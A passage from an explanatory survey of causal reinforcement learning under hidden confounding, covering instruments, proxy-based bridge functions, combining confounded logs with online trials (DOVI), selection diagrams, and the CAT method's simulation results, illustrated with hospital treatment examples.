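$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c_t\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\Delta(s_t,a_t)\,\Theta(s_t,i_t)}\big(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\right]$$

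Here $c_t$ is 1 if the demonstrator did what the nudge suggested and $-1$ otherwise. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the nudge raises the probability of the action, and $\Theta$ is the probability of that nudge in that state. In the hospital example, the weights for the policy of treating everyone are 5 or $-5$ for each treated patient and 0 for each untreated patient.

Like Kallus and Zhou's bounds, this equation requires a memoryless hidden variable, so it doesn't apply when the hidden variable is a persistent diagnosis. Fu and colleagues also prove a formula without this requirement, but it assumes endless episodes and multiplies together the weights from the steps of each episode. After ten treated steps in the example, the product would be nearly ten million in magnitude.

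The method then applies pessimism to the corrected values. It finds the combinations of values, nudge effects and nudge probabilities consistent with the log, and picks the policy whose worst-case value across those combinations is highest. For $N$ patients with $T$ decisions each, the gap in value between this policy and the best one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{NT}$.

Many decisions, such as setting a fare, involve a continuous range of actions. Shao looks for a reward function $f$ whose errors average to zero at every value of the instrument:

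$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - f(s,a) \,\big|\, s, i\big] = 0$$

This recovers the effect of the action if the hidden variable only adds to or subtracts from the reward, and if the instrument changes the action enough to distinguish candidate functions. Standard methods first predict the action from the instrument and then fit $f$, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. Shao designs the second step so that small errors in the first hardly affect it, and uses separate parts of the data for the two steps. Shao reports better results in the thesis than earlier methods achieved on several test problems, but the tests with synthetic data don't show how often a real log contains a valid instrument.

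Shao also applies this approach to imitation, using the recorded history as the instrument. Random disturbances may affect both an expert's present action and the recorded state, which misleads a policy trained to copy the expert. Older history helps predict the present state, and it is a valid instrument if disturbances fade quickly enough that those affecting the present action are unrelated to that history. A disturbance that lasted for the whole episode would make the instrument invalid.

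### Two noisy traces of the same thing

A proxy is a recorded trace of the hidden variable. Suppose that an ambulance crew notes whether a patient seems ill, and the patient answers the same question on a form that the doctor never reads. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a log of 9,000 patients from the sepsis ward, where the doctor follows the earlier 90% rule, 3,300 receive the aggressive treatment:

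| Ambulance note | Form says ill | Form says well | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,752 | 528 | 600 |
| Well | 528 | 492 | 375 |

Using the form alone as if it were the patient's true appearance doesn't remove the bias, because the form puts too many patients in the wrong group. The adjustment formula then gives success rates of 0.326 for the aggressive treatment and 0.320 for the mild one, when the true rates are 0.417 and 0.278.

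The second trace makes it possible to correct for the mistakes in the first. The analyst gives each answer on the form a score, $h_{\text{ill}}$ or $h_{\text{well}}$, so that the scores add up to the number of recoveries in both rows:

$$1752\,h_{\text{ill}} + 528\,h_{\text{well}} = 600, \qquad 528\,h_{\text{ill}} + 492\,h_{\text{well}} = 375$$

The solution is $h_{\text{ill}} = 1/6$ and $h_{\text{well}} = 7/12$. With these scores, ill-looking patients average 0.25 and well-looking patients average 0.5, which are their success rates under the aggressive treatment. In the whole log, 40% of forms are marked "ill", so the success rate if everyone received the aggressive treatment is $0.4\cdot\frac16 + 0.6\cdot\frac{7}{12} = \frac{5}{12}$, the true value. The same calculation for the mild treatment gives $\frac{5}{18}$, which is also correct.

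Liao and colleagues use a general version of this method. With $v$ for the ambulance note and $w$ for the form, the analyst finds a "bridge function" $h$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - h(w,a,s) \,\big|\, v,a,s\big] = 0, \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid s, do(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(w,a,s) \mid s\big]$$

Researchers also call such traces negative controls, because the treatment cannot affect the form and the ambulance note cannot affect recovery. Among patients with the same appearance and chart, the form must be unrelated to the treatment. Among those who also received the same treatment, the note must be unrelated to recovery and to the form. A patient who speaks little of the local language might seem drowsy to the ambulance crew and also misread the form, so the errors in the note and the form would no longer be independent.

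The traces must also be detailed enough to stand in for the hidden variable. Two yes-or-no notes generally cannot do this if the variable has three values. If the notes are barely better than guesses, the two equations become almost identical, and small chance errors can greatly change the solution.

### A gain of 65% from seeing a proxy

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, tested a method called PACE on three simulated decisions: choosing a dose, setting a price and bidding for an advert. In the dosing task, a patient's hidden sensitivity $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and the best dose is $1-u$. The demonstrator acts on a biased estimate of $u$. The log also contains a proxy, an unbiased but noisy reading of $u$.

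| Task | Policy that sees the proxy | Policy that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage | 0.703 | 0.431 |
| Pricing | 0.682 | 0.414 |
| Targeting | 0.752 | 0.452 |
| Average reward | 0.712 | 0.432 |

The survey attributes this gain of about 65% to successfully addressing hidden confounding, but even a learner with no confounding bias would do much worse without the proxy. The better policy has access to the proxy when it acts, so it can give different doses to different patients. If sensitivity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single dose is 0.5, which misses the right dose by 0.25 on average. A policy with access to a proxy with noise of 0.1, the level the survey mentions, can reduce that average error to about 0.08.

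PACE also trains its policy by behaviour cloning, so there are no biased value estimates to correct. The policy learns to copy the demonstrator's doses, including the mistakes that the proxy helps predict. An experiment could measure the benefit of removing bias by comparing two reward-based learners. Neither would use the proxy when acting, but one would use it during training to adjust its estimates.

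PACE does use rewards to estimate how well a policy would perform. Including the proxy cut the average error of these estimates from about 0.39 to 0.20, which is better evidence that the proxy reduces bias. However, their correlation with actual performance was still only about 0.17.

### Combining a confounded log with new trials

A confounded log can long delay a learner's switch to the better treatment, even when the learner runs its own trials. Suppose it pools the earlier log of 1,800 patients with its own results and always gives the treatment with the higher average. Ignoring chance, it would give the mild treatment to about 1,900 more patients before switching to the better one.

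Wang, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, combine the two sources without this problem. Their algorithm, DOVI, requires a log that records enough of the confounder for the adjustment formula to work, but the learner doesn't need to see those variables when it acts. For example, researchers might have patients' income in old records, while the deployed system does not.

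DOVI estimates values as weighted sums of features. For a logged step, the features $\phi(s,a,u)$ include the recorded confounder $u$. For the learner's own trials, where $u$ is unknown, DOVI uses the average features $\psi(s,a) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,\phi(s,a,u)$. The same weights $\omega$ fit both kinds of data, so the algorithm chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{trials}}\big(r + V(s') - \omega^\top\psi(s,a)\big)^2 + \sum_{\text{log}}\big(r + V(s') - \omega^\top\phi(s,a,u)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

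Here $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and the last term keeps the weights small. DOVI then adds a bonus to each action's value. The bonus is larger when the log and the trials together provide little information about that action. DOVI takes the action with the highest total, so its trials mainly gather information missing from the log.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward lost while learning. Without a log, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, which is the best possible rate. A log multiplies the bound by a factor that depends on how much the trials still have to add. If $n$ logged episodes and $K$ new ones cover all $d$ features evenly, that factor is about $\sqrt{K/(n+d)}$. With 10,000 logged episodes, 100 new ones and few features, it is about 0.1. (The paper also states that the factor shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when $n$ is at least $K^2$,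 but its own formula guarantees only $n^{-1/4}$.)

Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows either $P(u \mid s)$ or the average features. Under confounder shift, averages taken from the log would be wrong for the learner's own patients, and DOVI has no step like corrective trajectory sampling to account for this. DOVI would also fail if doctors reacted to something besides income that affects recovery and is missing from the log.

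A second version, DOVI+, handles a log that doesn't record the confounder at all. It needs a recorded intermediate variable $m$ that carries the action's entire effect. For a single decision, the calculation is

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_m P(m \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s)\, P(r \mid s, a', m)$$

The first sum uses the treatment's effect on $m$, which could be blood pressure an hour later. The second uses the effect of $m$ on recovery, averaged over the treatments patients received. If the drug also damaged the kidneys, the formula would leave out that damage. It would also fail if a patient's hidden condition affected blood pressure directly, as it very likely does in sepsis.

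Learning from upper bounds, described earlier, needs neither kind of record. But Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm of that kind has no long-run advantage over purely online learning, because its log never determines the effects exactly.

### When an effect holds somewhere else

A hospital that wants to use results from another hospital can draw a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with an extra marker, usually a square, pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two places. The variable may respond differently to its causes, or its unrecorded causes may be distributed differently. Leaving out a square amounts to claiming that the variable arises in the same way in both places.

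To check whether an effect carries over, the analyst deletes every arrow into the action, because the new policy will choose it. If the squares, written $C$, are then independent of the reward given the state, the effect is the same in both places:

$$(C \perp r \mid s) \ \text{ after the cut} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_{\text{new}}(r \mid s, do(a)) = P_{\text{old}}(r \mid s, do(a))$$

| What differs at the new hospital | Does the effect in each recorded state carry over? |
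|---|---|
| How doctors choose treatments | Yes |
| How common each recorded state is | Yes, if no hidden variable affects both the state and the reward |
| How common a hidden cause of recovery is | Not in general |
| How patients respond to treatment | Not in general |

The third row is confounder shift, which cut the new drug's success rate from 0.80 to 0.20. If both hospitals recorded the genetic variant, an analyst could take the success rate for each kind of patient from the old hospital and the share of each kind from the new one.

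### Two incomplete sources

Liao and colleagues combine two data sources when neither gives the right effect on its own. One of their examples is a strain of influenza in a particular region. The available records cover that strain in other regions and earlier strains in the same region.

Suppose a recorded lung condition, $w$, affects how well patients recover but doesn't depend on the treatment. In the other region, a drug cures 90% of patients without the condition and 40% of those with it, while rest cures 70% of both groups. Only 20% of patients there have the condition, so the drug cures 80% overall and looks better than rest. Older records from the target region show that 60% of flu patients there have the condition. The drug would cure only $0.4\cdot0.9 + 0.6\cdot0.4 = 60\%$ of patients in the target region, so rest is better there.

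In general, the target effect combines the reward mechanism from source 1 with the distribution of $w$ from source 2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}_1[r \mid s, do(w), do(a)]\; P_2(w \mid s)$$

Each source has to match the target in different respects:

| Mechanism | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the demonstrator chooses actions | May differ | May differ |
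| How $w$ depends on the recorded state | May differ | Must match |
| How the reward arises, including hidden influences on it | Must match | May differ |
| How the recorded state arises | Must match | May differ |

In the flu example, the method would fail if the new strain tended to infect younger people than earlier strains did, because the earlier records would then overstate how many of the new patients have the lung condition.

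The first factor in the formula still needs correction for confounding, because doctors in source 1 may have acted on hidden information. Since a hidden variable can affect both the treatment and $w$, Liao and colleagues use an instrument for each. If $w$ is instead a result of the treatment, such as the amount of drug in the blood, its distribution in source 2 may be confounded as well, and they correct that with proxies. For other causal diagrams, they use an existing algorithm by Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, which either finds a formula that combines the sources or reports that none exists.

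The method assumes that the hidden variable adds the same amount to the reward whatever the treatment. This excludes the case of the new drug, which works only in patients with the genetic variant. The hidden influences on reward must also have the same distribution in source 1 and the target. The method therefore handles hidden confounding and a change of population together only when the change is in something recorded, like the lung condition, so it doesn't solve the basic form of confounder shift.

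### Testing each part of the method

Liao and colleagues tested their method, CAT, and four versions of it that each left something out, in a simulation with six recorded states and five treatments. The table gives the typical error in the estimated reward of a treatment, averaged over 60 runs. For the incomplete versions, it gives the level at which the error stopped falling as the data grew.

| Method | Error |
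|---|---|
| CAT, 250 records per source | about 1.7 |
| CAT, 16,000 records per source | 0.085 |
| Source 1 only, with instruments | about 0.24 |
| Both sources combined, without instruments | about 0.30 |
| All data pooled, with no correction | about 0.31 |
| Source 2 only, with instruments | about 0.37 |

Correcting only for confounding or only for the change in population left a lasting error. Using source 2 alone was worse than not correcting at all, because the instruments accurately recovered a reward mechanism that was wrong for the target. But the full method needs a lot of data. No treatment's expected reward differed from the reference treatment's by more than about 0.5, so an error of 1.7 makes the estimates useless. Weaker instruments also led to worse policies.

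The second simulation had four states, four actions and five steps per episode. CAT's policy fell short of the best possible total reward by 0.119 with 1,000 episodes per source and by 0.005 with 32,000. Combining the sources without instruments left a shortfall of about 0.055, using source 1 alone left 0.02 to 0.04, and pooling everything left 0.44. When the researchers lengthened the episodes from two steps to ten, CAT's shortfall stayed about the same while the other methods' shortfalls grew.

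This second test doesn't quite match the theory for sequences. The theory requires $w$ to be unrelated to the hidden variable once the state is known, but in the simulation the hidden variable affects $w$. The hidden variable is also supposed to confound the next state, but the printed formula adds it equally to the score of every possible next state, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the code follows that formula, the hidden variable doesn't confound the transitions directly.

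By design, both simulations have valid instruments and a hidden variable that is equally common everywhere. The results therefore support the calculations and show that each correction matters when its assumptions hold. They don't test whether an analyst could find two suitable instruments in hospital records, or how wrong the policy would be if one were invalid.
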